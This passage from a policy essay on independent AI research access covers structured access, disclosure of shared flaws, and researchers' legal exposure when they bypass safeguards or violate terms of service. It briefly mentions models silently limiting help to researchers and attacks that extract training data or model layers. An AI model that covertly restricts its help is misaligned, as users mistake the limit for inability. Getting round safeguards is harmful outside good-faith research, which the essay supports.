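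| Shared facility | University groups use large models on hardware they couldn't afford | The operator and its funders | Access to closed weights, unless a developer supplies them |

Structured access can be better than open weights for studying commercial systems, because evaluators examine the closed model itself instead of a surrogate. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that companies could allow white-box access without handing over the weights, for example through secure remote connections or on company premises, with legal agreements to protect trade secrets.

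The difficulty is that researchers depend on the company, which can turn down an awkward project, end the access or insist on reviewing the paper. Even ordinary access can be unreliable. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) describes a US export restriction in June 2026 that effectively banned Claude Fable 5, and complaints at the time about Anthropic's "silent safeguards on AI researchers". If a model limits its help without telling the user, a researcher may mistake the limit for a lack of ability.

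Developers also have a security reason to be cautious about research APIs, because an API that returned everything a researcher might want would also return much of what someone distilling the model wants. Carlini and colleagues recovered a model's final layer from only limited information about its logits, and hidden reasoning is valuable for distillation. A safer design would run the researcher's analysis on the company's machines and return only the results, but the company would then have to inspect the code, and unexpected findings would be harder to follow up.

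Government testers already get some of the access that academics lack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and mixed results for safeguards and security. In tests by Britain's AISI, GLM-5.2 also performed similarly to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but more like the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. University researchers can check these findings because GLM-5.2's weights are public, but they can't check what a government finds when it tests a closed model with the safeguards off.

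Amodei wants governments to test every model above a certain capability level, open or closed, before release. Testing before release makes sense because weights can't be withdrawn once they are public. But the American government can't compel a Chinese company to wait. Licensing tests also wouldn't replace a research programme, because officials can decide whether a model is too dangerous without learning why it memorised one novel and forgot another.

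Shared facilities help researchers who can't afford the hardware for a model like GLM-5.3. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which the US National Science Foundation funds, hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers run experiments on the models' internal activity remotely. But the project depends on developers publishing weights, so it doesn't replace open release. A facility could host closed models too if companies trusted it with their weights, which are their most valuable files, but no leading company seems likely to do that soon.

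The substitutes work well for confirming a finding on a commercial system, but poorly for the open-ended work that produces the finding. There is therefore a strong research case for keeping existing weights available and for releasing more fully open models of moderate ability. The research case for releasing a new frontier model with dangerous cyber skills is much weaker, because older models can support most of the same research and few academics can run the new one. Supporters of such a release need to rely mainly on its value to defenders or its effect on concentrated power.

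### Telling companies about shared flaws

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. The researchers who recovered training data from ChatGPT, and those who later tested four commercial models for memorised books, waited 90 days. A company can add a filter in that time, but it may not be able to retrain a model.

The custom works less well for open-weight models. Z.ai can correct a flaw in its next release but not in copies that people have already downloaded, so keeping the flaw secret does little to protect users who don't install the new version. A delay may still protect closed models with the same flaw. The researcher therefore has to consider who else might be vulnerable, as Zou and colleagues did when they warned four companies about attacks they had developed on open models.

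*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a more systematic approach in which researchers file standard reports, companies accept reports about more than conventional security bugs, and a central body passes each report to every developer it might concern. This suits shared vulnerabilities, because one researcher is unlikely to know which of a dozen companies to contact. But circulating reports more widely makes a leak more likely. The central body would also have to warn some companies before anyone had tested their systems, so some warnings would be false alarms.

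### The legal position of researchers

To confirm a finding on a commercial model, researchers often have to violate its terms of service, such as by trying to bypass safeguards or sending large numbers of automated requests. The most likely penalty is a closed account, which can end a study halfway through. The company could also sue for breach of contract.

Researchers are less likely to face criminal prosecution in the United States than they once were. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the main federal hacking law narrowly, which made it hard to treat a breach of terms of service alone as a crime. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is unclear how much AI research it covers. Finding a way to take over someone's account is clearly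 security research, but testing whether a chatbot is biased or has memorised novels may not be.

Copyright law creates another risk, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. Researchers asked for one to cover research on bias and other harmful outputs in generative AI, and the Justice Department's computer crime section supported protecting such work.

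The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024 because it found that the problems researchers described, such as losing their accounts, came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms and not from Section 1201. An exemption wouldn't have stopped a company from closing an account. The Office did not decide that the research was illegal. The current exemptions run until October 2027, when researchers could try again, but the same objection will apply unless they can show that Section 1201 itself is obstructing their work.

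A promise from the companies to protect researchers would address the problem more directly. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows agreed disclosure rules. The technical one would protect researchers from losing their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

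HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published standard protections for AI researchers in January 2026. Companies that adopt them agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and make limited exceptions to their terms of service. Adoption is voluntary and covers only the company's own systems, so a researcher testing the same flaw on four chatbots could be protected for only one.

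These proposals also have to deal with the campaign against distillation, which has grown since Longpre and colleagues wrote theirs. An automated system may close a researcher's account before anyone considers whether the work was in good faith. Longpre and colleagues' proposal to let independent reviewers, such as universities, approve researchers in advance would help, because the company could exempt approved accounts from automatic bans. But unaffiliated researchers, who have the least money for lawyers, might also find it hardest to get approval.
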